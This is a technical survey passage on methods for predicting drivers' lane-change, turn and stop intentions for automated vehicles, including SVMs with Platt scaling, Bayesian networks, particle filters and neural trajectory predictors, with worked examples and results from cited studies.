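A score of 2 means that the car is twice as far from the boundary as the edge of the margin. It doesn't say how often such cars change lanes, and the same car could get a different score from an SVM trained with another value of C. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, converts scores into probabilities with an S-shaped curve:

P(lane change | score) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B))

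Software fits A and B to recordings that the SVM didn't train on, choosing the values that make the actual outcomes most probable. Training scores would be a poor guide because training has already pushed most of them outside the margin. If A is −2 and B is 1, a score of 0, which is the SVM's decision boundary, corresponds to a probability of 27% rather than 50%. A score of 1 corresponds to 73% and a score of 2 to 95%.

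Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it works with little data, but it can't correct errors that don't follow an S-shape. It also reflects the class frequencies in the recordings used to fit it, so probabilities fitted on balanced data still need correcting for the rarity of lane changes. For three classes, software can convert each pairwise SVM's score to a probability and then combine the probabilities.

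### Flickering predictions

Successive windows overlap heavily, so scores usually change gradually. But when a score is near zero, a little measurement noise can change the class. At ten windows per second, scores of 0.10, −0.05, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.12 would switch the class between "left" and "keep" four times in less than half a second.

In *Learning-based approach for online lane change intention prediction*, Kumar and colleagues (2013) dealt with this by passing the SVM's class probabilities through a Bayesian filter and basing the final prediction on the filter's output. Probabilities preserve information that class labels discard, because 51% and 99% would both become "left". However, the filter should divide each probability by the frequency of its class in the training data, for the same reason as with boosted trees. Kumar and colleagues collected their data from several drivers on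 several highways, using a lane tracker in a passenger car.

In the best measurement of a filter's effect, Kılınç and colleagues found that filtering cut the flip rate of boosted trees by about a third at similar accuracy. A similar benefit for SVMs is plausible, since they also classify each window separately.

### Early results on lane changes

Mandalia and Salvucci (2005), in *Using Support Vector Machines for Lane-Change Detection*, were among the first to apply SVMs to this problem. Their data came from an instrumented vehicle and covered both the driver's behavior and the surroundings. Their SVMs outperformed "mind tracking", an earlier technique that compares a driver's actions with those of simulated drivers who have different intentions. The SVMs were especially good at detecting lane changes early.

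In this line of work, "early" detection can mean detection after the maneuver has begun. *Real time prediction of multi class lane changing intentions* cites an earlier sliding-window SVM that made 87% of its correct detections within 0.3 seconds of the start of the maneuver, so it recognized lane changes quickly but did not anticipate them. The 87% excludes lane changes that the SVM missed.

Woo and Ji credit Mandalia and Salvucci with using the variance of a car's lateral position. An automated vehicle can measure this from outside, so at least this feature of the work also applies to other drivers' cars.

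### Drivers about to run a red light

The largest of these tests did observe drivers from outside the car. In *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set*, Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2012) predicted whether drivers approaching a traffic light would stop or run it. Radar units at an intersection in Christiansburg, Virginia, tracked cars from about 150 meters away, and the drivers didn't know about the study.

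Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2015), in *System and Method for Providing Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections*, a patent on the same work, describe the method in detail. The features are the mean and variance of distance to the intersection, speed and acceleration over the last seven measurements, or 0.7 seconds. Ten times a second, an SVM labels the driver "compliant" or "violating". A filter then estimates the probability that the driver is compliant from the last 15 labels:

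P(compliant) = (S + p) / (S + V + 2p)

S and V are the weighted counts of "compliant" and "violating" labels. The newest label has weight 1, and each earlier label has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. The small constant p, about 0.1 here, represents the starting assumption that both labels are equally likely. The software predicts a violation unless the result is above 0.9.

With 14 "compliant" labels followed by one "violating" label, the probability is 0.86, so the software issues a warning. If the single "violating" label is the oldest of the 15, the probability is 0.96 and there is no warning. One "violating" label among the last four always triggers a warning. At these settings, the filter does little to suppress a single recent error and mainly makes the system cautious, which is reasonable when a missed violation could lead to a collision with a car running a red light.

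The researchers trained the classifiers on 2,000 compliant and 200 violating approaches and tested them on another 8,000 compliant and 800 violating ones. The table gives the share of violators detected when 5% of compliant drivers triggered a false alarm. The warning time is the estimated time until the car reaches the intersection. The last column gives results for a simple physical rule that predicts a violation when stopping would require braking too hard.

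| Warning time | SVM with filter | Hidden Markov models | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 83.4% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| 1.6 s | 71.1% | 64.5% | 53.5% |
| 2.0 s | 65.2% | 58.6% | 44.6% |

The SVM's advantage over the physical rule grows from 10 to 21 percentage points as the warning time gets longer. A car at 15 meters per second that is one second from the line would have to brake at 7.5 meters per second squared to stop, so its speed and distance nearly determine whether it will. If the car is two seconds away, braking at half that rate is enough, and the driver's earlier behavior becomes more informative.

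At 1.6 seconds, the SVM detected about 569 of the 800 violators and raised 400 false alarms, for a precision of 59%. This figure is more realistic than most because the test had ten drivers who stopped for every violator, close to the ratio of about eight to one among the recorded drivers whom the researchers classified. But all the data came from one intersection, so the results don't show how well the classifier would work at others.

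The scores are for the SVM and filter together, so they don't show how much each contributed. In *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011) report an earlier test with 400 approaches, which produced a less clear ranking. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the SVM detected 74% of violators. At about 11%, the hidden Markov models detected 95% of violators and the SVM 90%.

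### A much larger lead that may not be real

Amsalu and colleagues found a far bigger difference between the two methods. Their SVMs classified 97.9% of windows correctly, compared with 62.0% for hidden Markov models. The data came from a Honda Accord that several participants drove around Columbus, Ohio.

The comparison uses only 50 maneuvers, including six left turns and five right turns. The researchers split these into 5,443 overlapping windows, then assigned windows rather than whole maneuvers to the training and test sets, so the test set can contain near-copies of training windows. An SVM with a radial basis kernel can readily benefit from this because it classifies by similarity to stored training examples. Each maneuver also included the five seconds after the car entered the intersection, when a turn is usually obvious from the yaw rate.

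The SVM's lead of about six or seven points in the Virginia data is a better guide to the difference between the methods, because the researchers divided that data by whole approaches. A reasonable explanation for the lead is that a hidden Markov model has to describe how compliant and violating drivers behave, including unusual cases, while an SVM only has to find the boundary between the two groups.

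### Relevance vector machines

A relevance vector machine uses the same kind of weighted sum of kernels as an SVM, but includes the S-shaped curve in the model from the start, so it produces probabilities directly. Training initially assumes that each weight is close to zero and estimates from the data how far each one may depart from zero. Most weights shrink to zero, so the model usually compares each new vector with fewer examples than an SVM does.

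In *Lane Change Intent Analysis Using Robust Operators and Sparse Bayesian Learning*, McCall, Wipf and colleagues (2005) applied this approach, more generally called sparse Bayesian learning, to the car's own driver. They used one-second windows of steering, pedal positions, speed, lane position and head movement. To smooth the output, they added a quantile filter, which replaces each value with a quantile, such as the median, of several neighboring values. With a median of five, a single output of 90% among values near 20% would be removed.

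Their test avoided the problem of abandoned lane changes by measuring false alarms on recordings in which nobody tried to change lanes. They measured detections on separate recordings with many lane changes. The table shows the detection rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a detection rate of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Time before lane change | With head movement | Without head movement |
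|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 95% | 86% |
| 3.0 s | 86% | 77% |

Head movement added nine points at both times. McCall and colleagues attribute the benefit to the curved highways they chose, where drivers often wander within the lane and the car's path alone is misleading. Both versions also used steering and pedal data, which an automated vehicle wouldn't have for another car.

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% of lane-keeping samples adds up to three seconds of false alarms per minute of lane keeping, and a rate of 14% adds up to more than eight seconds. The study included only three drivers, so it provides little evidence of how much performance varies from person to person.

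Morris, Doshi and Trivedi (2011) extended this research with a real-time, on-road system that detected a driver's intention to change lanes seconds in advance. They emphasized the difficulties of moving intent prediction out of the laboratory.

### Boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees now fill much the same role as SVMs. Both classify a fixed-length vector, but the trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to its values instead of measuring its similarity to stored examples.

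For two classes, the model adds the trees' outputs to a starting value, all in log-odds. Suppose the starting value is −3, or about a 5% chance of a lane change. One tree adds 1.5 because the car is drifting faster than 0.2 meters per second, and another adds 1 because a slow truck is less than 40 meters ahead. The total is −0.5, or about a 38% chance.

Decision trees don't need features on a common scale, since each split compares one feature with a threshold. They can also ignore an uninformative feature, whereas a radial basis kernel includes every feature in its distances. In the 2026 tests by Kılınç and colleagues, boosted trees matched or beat a transformer's published results, so a neural network isn't necessarily more accurate for short windows of hand-picked features.

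### Small data, missing inputs and time

SVMs can learn from fairly little data. The classifier in the Virginia tests trained on 2,200 approaches, and evaluating a new one took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The hidden Markov models took 2 milliseconds, so speed isn't a reason to prefer either. But an SVM can slow down as training data grow, because it compares each new vector with every support vector.

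Missing measurements are a more serious problem. The software can't calculate the distance used in a kernel if either vector lacks a value, so it has to fill the value in, as it does for boosted trees. If the filled-in value is unlike anything in the training data, the vector may be far from every support vector. All the kernels are then close to zero, so the score is close to b whatever the car is doing.

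An SVM also has no information about time beyond what engineers include in its input window. A longer window adds features and requires a longer uninterrupted view of the target vehicle. After a two-second blockage, a one-second window contains no measurements of that vehicle, and the SVM, unlike a Bayesian filter, has no earlier estimate to use instead.

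## Dynamic Bayesian networks

A dynamic Bayesian network estimates a driver's intent together with other unknowns that affect a car's motion, such as which lane it is in. Each unknown is a separate variable, and the network specifies which variables directly influence which others. Like a Bayesian filter, it uses its probabilities from one moment to calculate those for the next, which a support vector machine (SVM) does not do.

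### A graph repeated over time

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences. The arrows can't form a loop. Each node's probabilities depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it, so the probability of a complete set of values is a product:

P(all variables) = product over variables of P(variable | its parents)

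A dynamic network repeats this graph at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) describes hidden Markov models and Kalman filters as special cases of dynamic networks. A hidden Markov model is the simplest version for discrete intents. It has one hidden variable per step, with one arrow to the next hidden variable and another to the current measurement.

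Splitting the hidden state into several variables can greatly reduce the number of probabilities that software has to learn. Suppose a model tracks three possible lanes, three possible turns and whether the driver will stop. As a single variable, this state has 18 values, and its transition matrix has 324 entries. Suppose instead that the lane depends only on the previous lane, the turn depends only on the previous turn and the current lane, and stopping depends only on its previous value and the current turn. The three tables then have 9, 27 and 12 entries, 48 in total. The tables are smaller because the network leaves out arrows between some variables, and each missing arrow assumes that one variable does not directly depend on another, which may be wrong.

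Evidence can reach the intent node from both its causes and its effects. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) uses both to predict whether a driver will stop at a yellow light:

P(intent | causes, effects) is proportional to P(intent | causes) × product over effects of P(effect | intent)

For example, the distance to the stop line is a cause, and braking is an effect. If 70% of drivers at a certain distance stop, and slight braking is three times as common among those who stop, then a driver who brakes slightly at that distance has about an 88% probability of stopping. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a similar network to estimate whether a driver will yield to an automated vehicle that wants to change lanes.

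### A network for an intersection

*Turn Prediction at Generalized Intersections* (Tang, Khokhar and Gupta, 2015) describes a network with five kinds of node and suggests adding a sixth for the turn signal.

| Node | What it represents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Left, right or straight | – |
| Lane | The lane from which the car enters the intersection | Intent |
| Controls | Acceleration and change of direction | Intent, previous controls, and the car's place in its lane |
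| Motion | True position and velocity | Previous motion and controls |
| Measurements | Observed position and velocity | Current motion |
| Turn signal (optional) | Left, right or off | Intent |

The intent and the lane stay fixed while the car drives through the intersection. The arrow runs from intent to lane because drivers choose a lane to suit their turn, but the lane is also evidence of the intent, which can be inferred from it using Bayes' rule.

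The controls node connects the intent to what the car does. For each type of turn, the software learns how drivers accelerate and steer, given their distance from the intersection, their distance from the lane center and their angle to the lane. The motion node then follows simple physics:

new speed = old speed + acceleration × time step + noise

new heading = old heading + change of direction + noise

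The measurements are scattered around the vehicle's true motion in a bell curve. Because the model represents the measured and true motion separately, a one-meter error in the measured position isn't necessarily interpreted as a swerve.

The turn-signal node has to allow for drivers who turn without signaling and for signals that don't precede a turn. *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012) uses the layout of the intersection to estimate how likely each signal is for each maneuver. *Generic Driver Intent Inference based on Parametric Models* (Liebner, Ruhhammer and colleagues, 2013) assumes a 2% chance that a driver going straight has signaled in a given direction.

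These networks also use where the driver started signaling. In more than 200 right turns, drivers started signaling an average of 56 meters before the turn, with a standard deviation of 25 meters. A signal that starts 150 meters before a corner is therefore weak evidence of a turn there, and may be for an earlier side street.

### When a driver breaks a lane rule

Suppose a car is in a lane marked for left turns only, and 98% of drivers in that lane turn left while 2% go straight. The car then fails to slow down. If the likelihood of this is 0.1 for a driver turning left and 0.6 for one going straight, the probability of going straight becomes:

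(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11

Two more observations with the same likelihoods, each counted as new evidence, raise the probability to 42% and then 82%. Without the lane rule, the network would have started from equal probabilities, and the first observation would have raised it to 86%. The rule makes the network more accurate for the 98% of drivers who follow it and slower to identify the 2% who don't, such as the driver in the Cruise collision who went straight from a turn lane.

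Engineers could instead treat the rule as absolute and give going straight a probability of zero. If the software assigns the lane a probability of 100%, no evidence can change its prediction. But suppose it gives a 90% chance that the car is in the left-turn lane and a 10% chance that it is in a neighboring lane for going straight. After the first observation, the probability of going straight and the probability that the car is in the neighboring lane both rise to 40%. The prediction of the maneuver improves, but the estimate of the car's position gets worse because the network treats the illegal maneuver as a measurement error.

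Ordinary positioning equipment often leaves it uncertain which lane a vehicle is in. Liebner and colleagues cite errors ranging from a few centimeters to two or three meters, the largest of which span most of a lane's width, so their software assigns a probability to each nearby lane.

### Particle filtering

Calculating exact probabilities in a dynamic Bayesian network is usually impractical when the network combines discrete variables such as intent with continuous ones such as speed. A particle filter approximates these probabilities with many guesses, called particles. In *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments*, by Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues (2018), each particle describes an entire scene, including every vehicle's position, speed, route and next action.

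The filter works in four steps:

1. Sample: draw particles that fit the first measurement, with intents chosen from the prior.
2. Move: have each particle choose an action that suits its intent, and calculate where the car would be at the next time step.
3. Weight: when the next measurement arrives, give each particle a weight according to how probable that measurement would be if the particle were correct.
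4. Resample: draw a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities equal to the weights, so that good guesses are copied and bad ones tend to disappear.

The filter then repeats the last three steps for each new measurement.

Here is an example with four particles, for a car approaching an intersection at 10 meters per second. Half a second later, the measured speed is 9.3 meters per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

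| Intent | Acceleration chosen | Predicted speed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | 0.04 |
| Straight | −0.4 m/s² | 9.8 m/s | 0.14 |
| Left | −1.0 m/s² | 9.5 m/s | 0.46 |
| Left | −2.0 m/s² | 9.0 m/s | 0.35 |

The probability of an intent is the total weight of its particles, so the probability of a left turn is about 82%. Resampling would most likely keep two copies of the third particle and one of the fourth. The copies separate at the next step because the filter samples an acceleration for each one independently.

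With only four particles, both "straight" particles could easily disappear in one round of resampling, and the filter could then no longer predict that the car will go straight. Schulz and colleagues use 1,000 particles and give each a 0.1% chance of being replaced by a new one drawn from the latest measurement. Like the small transition probabilities in a hidden Markov model, this keeps every intent possible.

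### Computing cost

More particles make the estimate more accurate but take longer to process. Schulz and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds of computing for each 0.2-second step, in a scene with three vehicles that each had three possible routes. Their code wasn't optimized, but at that speed it would fall behind real traffic.

The number of combinations is a more fundamental problem. Three vehicles with three possible routes each have 27 combinations, and six have 729. Schulz and colleagues predict a separate future for each combination that remains among the particles, and they acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of vehicles and intentions.

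The method in *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013) avoids much of this computation by not predicting paths. With 400 particles for two vehicles, the software ran ten times a second on a dual-core computer.

Trentin, Ma and colleagues (2023) added a path predictor to the same kind of network in *Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments*. In four test scenes, the combined system took between 3.2 and 6.0 seconds to predict only four seconds ahead. When a small neural network was used to calculate likely accelerations, the time fell to between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds. Most of the original computing time was therefore spent predicting paths rather than estimating intent.

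### A test at six intersections

Tang and colleagues compared their network with an SVM and a set of hidden Markov models. They drove one instrumented car through five T-junctions and one four-way intersection. Three of the six had traffic lights and three had stop signs. They discarded 28 of the 403 recorded drives, mostly because of large GPS errors. They trained the models on 80% of the remaining 375 drives and tested them on the other 20%, or about 75 drives.

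The table gives the share of correct predictions at four distances from the entrance to the intersection. Tang and colleagues trained separate models for each distance.

| Method | 2.8 m before | At the entrance | 2.8 m after | 5.6 m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 88.4% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| SVM | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Hidden Markov models | 79.1% | 77.0% | 84.6% | 90.8% |

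Guessing at random among the permitted options would be right 54% of the time, because drivers had an average of only 1.85 options.

The paper reports more than 90% accuracy 1.6 seconds before the intersection. This appears to be the SVM's result at 2.8 meters, since the network scored below 90% there. A car that takes 1.6 seconds to cover 2.8 meters is moving at about 6 kilometers per hour, slightly faster than walking pace. At 36 kilometers per hour, the same distance would give 0.28 seconds of warning.

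The network scored below the SVM before the car began to turn, when the traffic rules, which only the network used, should have helped most. Its small lead came after the car had entered the intersection. The differences are too small to rank the two methods, since 2.2 percentage points is fewer than two drives out of 75. They also can't show whether the rules are useful, because the methods differ in other ways. A better test would compare the same network with and without the rules.

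The hidden Markov models had a further disadvantage because the version scored did not use speed or acceleration, so their low accuracy is weak evidence against the method itself.

Tang and colleagues describe their model as suitable for intersections in general, but they probably tested their models on intersections that were also in the training data, since they divided the data by drive and don't mention holding out any whole intersections. The recordings came from GPS equipment in the turning car. Tang and colleagues assume that other cars would send such data by radio, but an automated vehicle usually has to rely on its own sensors.

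### Slowing for a turn or for traffic

Tang and colleagues' network doesn't include other vehicles, so it could misclassify a driver slowing down for traffic as one about to turn. *Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections* argues that treating vehicles independently in this way makes collision risk estimates unusable for driver assistance.

Schulz and colleagues show how the mistake happens in a simulated scene where a driver waits for a car with the right of way before turning left. A version of their model that uses the map but ignores other vehicles predicts a right turn, because that route has the tightest bend and the lowest expected speed. The full model gives a right turn a low probability, because a driver turning right would have had no reason to wait. In a real scene where a car slowed behind another, the full model correctly gave all three routes about the same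 probability. Across the dataset, however, the two versions performed similarly, because most scenes involved little interaction between vehicles.

Liebner, Klanner and colleagues (2013), in *Velocity-based Driver Intent Inference at Urban Intersections*, separate the two reasons for slowing down with a formula from traffic simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / u)⁴ − (wanted gap / actual gap)²]

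Here *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *v* is the current speed and *u* is the speed the driver would choose at that point on an empty road. If both cars are traveling at the same speed, the desired gap is 2 meters plus the distance they cover in 0.8 seconds.

For a driver going straight, *u* stays constant. For one about to turn, it falls as the corner approaches. Liebner and colleagues estimate it either from recorded turns or from the map:

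highest speed in the bend = √(sideways acceleration the driver accepts × radius of the bend)

A driver who accepts 2.75 meters per second squared would take a bend with a 10-meter radius at about 5.2 meters per second.

Suppose a car is traveling at 12 meters per second and *a* is 2 meters per second squared. At this point on the road, *u* is 14 meters per second for a driver going straight and 11 for one about to turn right. On an empty road, the formula predicts that the first driver will accelerate at 0.92 meters per second squared and the second will brake at 0.83. If the car brakes at 0.7, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, the probability of a turn rises from 50% to about 71%.

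Now suppose another car is 15 meters ahead, traveling at the same speed. The formula predicts that a driver going straight will brake at 0.28 and one about to turn will brake at 2.03. The observed braking of 0.7, which suggested a turn on an empty road, now lowers the probability of a turn to about 37%.

The full method compares the car's motion with 36 hypotheses, which combine four intents with three speed profiles and three values of *a*. The intents are going straight, stopping at the light, turning right, and turning right but stopping for pedestrians first. The method uses an ordinary Bayesian network and data from the last second. One version averages the scores from that second instead of multiplying them, so that nearly identical frames don't count as separate evidence. That version took less than a millisecond per update.

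The researchers tested the method on 165 right turns and 80 straight crossings by four drivers at one intersection. It worked best with no car ahead and worst when the car ahead was turning right. The following driver is then expected to brake whether turning right or going straight, so speed is weak evidence of that driver's intent.

The follow-up study, *Generic Driver Intent Inference based on Parametric Models*, is a stronger test because it covered 12 drivers and five intersections that hadn't been used to set the model's parameters. The data included 155 right turns and 244 straight crossings. The software predicted right turns about three seconds before the car reached the pedestrian crossing.

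| Information used, in addition to the map | Right turns detected | False alarms when going straight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 31% |
| Speed | 97% | 30% |
| Speed and turn signal | 97% | 2% |
| Speed, with every signal changed to "off" | 67% | 0% |

The second row is closest to the information an automated vehicle has if it can't see the turn signal. Using speed detects almost every turn but gives a false alarm for 30% of drivers going straight. Liebner and colleagues found that speed failed mainly when cars were moving very slowly, such as behind another vehicle or just after a red light.

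Adding the turn signal nearly eliminated the false alarms, but the drivers knew they were in a study and signaled more reliably than drivers usually do. When a driver forgets to signal (last row), the software treats the unlit signal as evidence against a turn, and in a third of the turns this outweighs the evidence from the car's speed.

### What a driver intends and what the rules expect

The 2013 report by Lefèvre and colleagues includes a separate node for what traffic rules expect of each driver. The network measures risk as the probability that a driver intends to go when the rules require a stop:

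risk = P(driver intends to go and should stop | measurements)

In the network, the expected behavior at a stop sign is always to stop. At a give-way sign, the network calculates when each car would reach the intersection at its current speed. If a driver without priority would arrive in two seconds and a car with priority in five, the driver has a gap of three seconds. The network then estimates the probability that this gap is too short, using data on the gaps drivers usually accept.

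The expectation also influences the estimated intention. If a driver's previous intention matches what is now expected under the rules, the network assigns a 90% probability that it will continue. If the two conflict, the network assigns equal probabilities to stopping and going, and the estimate then depends on the car's motion. With 400 equally weighted particles, the risk is the share in which the driver intends to go but should stop. If there are 140 of these, the risk is 35%, above the warning threshold of 30%.

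Lefèvre and colleagues set the 90% by hand. They use the same figure for the chance that a driver's planned turn stays the same from one step to the next, reasoning that drivers rarely change their minds. But at ten steps per second, it would mean that about two thirds of drivers change their planned turn at least once within a second. The figure makes more sense as a way to keep other turns possible in the model than as an estimate of how often drivers change their plans.

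In simulations, the software detected all 240 collisions at least 0.6 seconds ahead, and 80% of them at least two seconds ahead. It raised no false alarms in 240 safe scenarios. But the cars in those scenarios always passed the crossing point at least three seconds apart. The test therefore included no close but harmless encounters, which are the most likely source of false alarms.

The software detected drivers about a second earlier, on average, when they ran a stop sign than when they stopped and then pulled out in front of another car. Failing to slow down is evidence that a driver will run the sign, but there is no evidence that a stopped driver will pull out until the car starts to move. Left turns across oncoming traffic were the hardest to predict, partly because no line on the road shows where the driver should wait.

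The researchers also staged 90 dangerous encounters between two real cars that shared their positions by radio. In every case, the warning came early enough for the driver to brake. According to the 2012 report by Lefèvre and colleagues, the drivers were ready to brake as soon as they heard the warning, and the car with priority was limited to 40 kilometers per hour.

That report also used 320 simulated collisions to estimate how many each response could prevent:

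| Response | Driver ran a stop sign | Driver stopped, then pulled out |
|---|---|---|
| Brake the offending car automatically | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| Warn the offending driver | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Brake the car with priority automatically | 75.2% | 30.3% |
| Warn the driver with priority | 20.7% | 3.0% |

An automated vehicle with priority can't brake the other driver's car, so its options are closest to those in the third row. By this estimate, braking would prevent about three quarters of the collisions with drivers who ran a stop sign, but less than a third of those with drivers who stopped first and then pulled out.

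The risk score is the probability that a driver is about to break a rule, not the probability of a collision. A driver who rolls through a stop sign gets a high score even if the road is empty. An automated vehicle must therefore still predict whether and when the other car will cross its path.

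## Neural networks and the move from intent classes to predicted paths

A neural network learns its own features from recorded motion, so engineers don't have to choose which averages or traffic formulas to give it. It can predict a path as well as a maneuver, and many recent systems output only paths. These systems often still represent intent, as a set of possible paths, each with a probability.

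### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a car's motion one frame at a time and keeps a list of numbers, h, as its memory. At each frame it combines the new measurements, x, with the previous memory:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Training sets W, U and b, and the tanh function keeps the memory between −1 and 1. Suppose the memory is a single number, x is the car's speed toward the lane line, W is 1, U is 0.9 and b is 0. A drift of 0.3 meters per second that lasts three frames raises the memory to 0.29, 0.51 and 0.64. If the drift lasts only one frame, the memory falls back to 0.23 by the third frame. A Bayesian filter also responds more to a sustained drift than to a brief one, but its memory consists of intent probabilities, while a network's memory can hold other information that proved useful in training.

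Simple recurrent networks forget quickly. The usual version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds a second memory, c:

c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × new content

The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current measurements and h. If f stays at 0.99, 74% of a stored value remains after 30 frames, compared with 4% if f is 0.9. A final layer converts the memory into one score per intent, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

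P(intent) = exp(score of that intent) / sum over all intents of exp(score)

### Attention and transformers

An LSTM has to process frames in order. Attention instead compares any two frames, or any two vehicles, directly. For each item, the network calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of d numbers. The weight that item i gives to item j is:

weight_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / sum over l of exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

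The output for item i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If a slow truck ahead scores 2 and two cars behind score 0 each, the truck gets about 79% of the weight. The weights depend on the scene, so the same network can give the truck little weight when the gap to it is growing.

A transformer stacks many layers of attention. It can process a whole history at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the history's length, from 900 for 30 frames to 3,600 for 60.

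Attention can also improve other networks. In *Lane Change Intention Recognition and Vehicle Status Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yuan, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) added attention to a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the motion history. Accuracy rose from 96.14% to 98.20% on data from 1,023 vehicles on a single stretch of freeway.

### Learned features and hand-built ones

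Learned features aren't always better. The 2026 version of *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* compares networks that received raw tracks with boosted trees that received hand-built features. Some of these features describe the current state, such as the size of a gap. Others describe how it is changing. If a gap in the left lane is 40 meters long and shrinking by 8 meters per second, and a driver needs at least 12 meters, the gap will remain usable for:

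(40 − 12) / 8 = 3.5 seconds

The table gives F1 scores for predictions made three seconds ahead, averaged over the three intents. The researchers tested every model at sites that weren't in its training data. They counted the three seconds back from the car's first steady sideways movement, which makes the task harder than predicting a line crossing.

| Model | highD | exiD |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, current state only | 87.6% | 78.2% |
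| LSTM, raw tracks | 84.3% | 68.8% |
| Transformer, raw tracks | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Trees, changes over time | 88.3% | 82.1% |
| Changes over time plus learned features | 88.7% | 85.3% |

The transformer came last on both datasets, although it had beaten the LSTM when predicting one second ahead. Early cues are weak and lane changes are rare, so a network has few examples from which to learn that a shrinking gap matters. The combined model did best, which suggests that the network also learned patterns the hand-built features didn't capture. Its advantage was largest on exiD, where cars merge and leave at ramps. Removing the features that describe whether a maneuver is physically feasible lowered its score the most there, by 2.7 points.

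### Several paths with probabilities

A multimodal trajectory predictor outputs several candidate paths, called modes, and a probability for each:

P(path) = sum over modes of P(mode) × P(path | mode)

The modes can be named maneuvers but don't have to be. Asamoah and colleagues trace the approach through MultiPath, which starts from a fixed set of typical paths called anchors, to models such as MTR, which use learned vectors called motion queries.

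Such modes carry information about intent even when they have no names. Suppose a model predicts six paths. Three stay in the lane at different speeds, with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 15%. Two move into the left lane, with probabilities of 15% and 10%, and one moves into the right lane, with a probability of 5%. Adding the probabilities for each destination lane gives a 25% probability of a left lane change.

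### One model from input to output

In July 2026, Asamoah and colleagues published a model that has three named modes and predicts the intent and path of up to six vehicles at once. It uses three seconds of motion at 10 frames per second to predict the next four seconds.

1. For each vehicle and frame, the software records speed, acceleration, displacement and lane. It links vehicles that are in the same or adjacent lanes and less than 100 meters apart. Each link holds the gap, the relative speed and an estimated time to collision.
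2. The network converts each vehicle's data into a list of 128 numbers, h, and each link's data into a list of 64, g.
3. It scores how much vehicle j matters to vehicle i, using both vehicles and the link between them, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. It updates each vehicle with information from its neighbors, and repeats this step and the previous one three times per frame:

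   new h_i = ReLU(W_s h_i + sum over j of weight_ij × W_m [h_j, g_ij])

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. A second attention step then combines the 30 frames, giving more weight to the informative ones. A small network converts the result into probabilities for the intents keep, left and right. Three other networks each produce a path for one intent, and the final path is the average of the three, weighted by those probabilities.

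The last step can bring back an average path along the lane line, which the separate modes are meant to prevent. Suppose the probabilities are 49% for keep, 49% for left and 2% for right, and a lane change moves the car 3.6 meters sideways. The final path then ends about 1.7 meters to the left, almost on the line. Training encourages this because it penalizes the squared error of the averaged path, and an average minimizes squared error. A planner could use the three separate paths instead, but training never compares each one with what the driver did.

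Average errors are still low. For predictions four seconds ahead, the path error was 1.34 meters on one NGSIM highway and 1.49 meters on the other, compared with 2.14 and 2.23 meters for the best competing model. On highD it was 1.33 meters. Three seconds before the car entered the new lane, the F1 scores on highD were 91% for left lane changes and 89% for right ones.

Modeling the interactions among vehicles accounts for much of the performance on NGSIM. A version that used only the target vehicle's motion had an average F1 score of 62%. Adding the other vehicles raised it to 68%, and linking them in a graph raised it to 75%. The full model reached 91%.

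Training also penalizes predictions that put two vehicles within 2 meters of each other. This still happened in 8.7% of scenes on one NGSIM highway, compared with 10.9% for the best competing model. These figures probably understate the problem, since a car is more than 4 meters long and two predicted cars in the same lane could overlap even when this measure puts them more than 2 meters apart. Speed is also a limitation, since one scene took 168 milliseconds to process on a data-center chip, while a new frame arrived every 100 milliseconds.

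### When no mode fits

The probabilities of the modes add up to one, so a maneuver outside the set gets no probability. Suppose a driver pulls halfway into the left lane, notices a fast car and swings back. If a model has only "keep" and "left" paths, its "left" path may match the first two seconds well and then be off by a full lane width.

The choice of data can hide this error. Asamoah and colleagues excluded tracks with two lane changes in opposite directions within five seconds, because many of these are labeling errors. This is a reasonable way to clean NGSIM, but it also removes real cases of drivers pulling out and coming back, in both the training and test data. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* leaves out samples with more than one lane change within the horizon, and lists aborted and successive lane changes among the behaviors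 its three classes don't fully capture.

Unnamed modes can fail in the same way. A common training method corrects only the mode closest to the path the driver took. This keeps the paths distinct, but with six modes and thousands of ordinary drives, all six may cover common maneuvers. A common metric also scores only the closest of the six paths, so a model can score well even if it gives the correct path a probability of 1%, and a planner might ignore a path with such a low probability.

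### Explanations from a causal model

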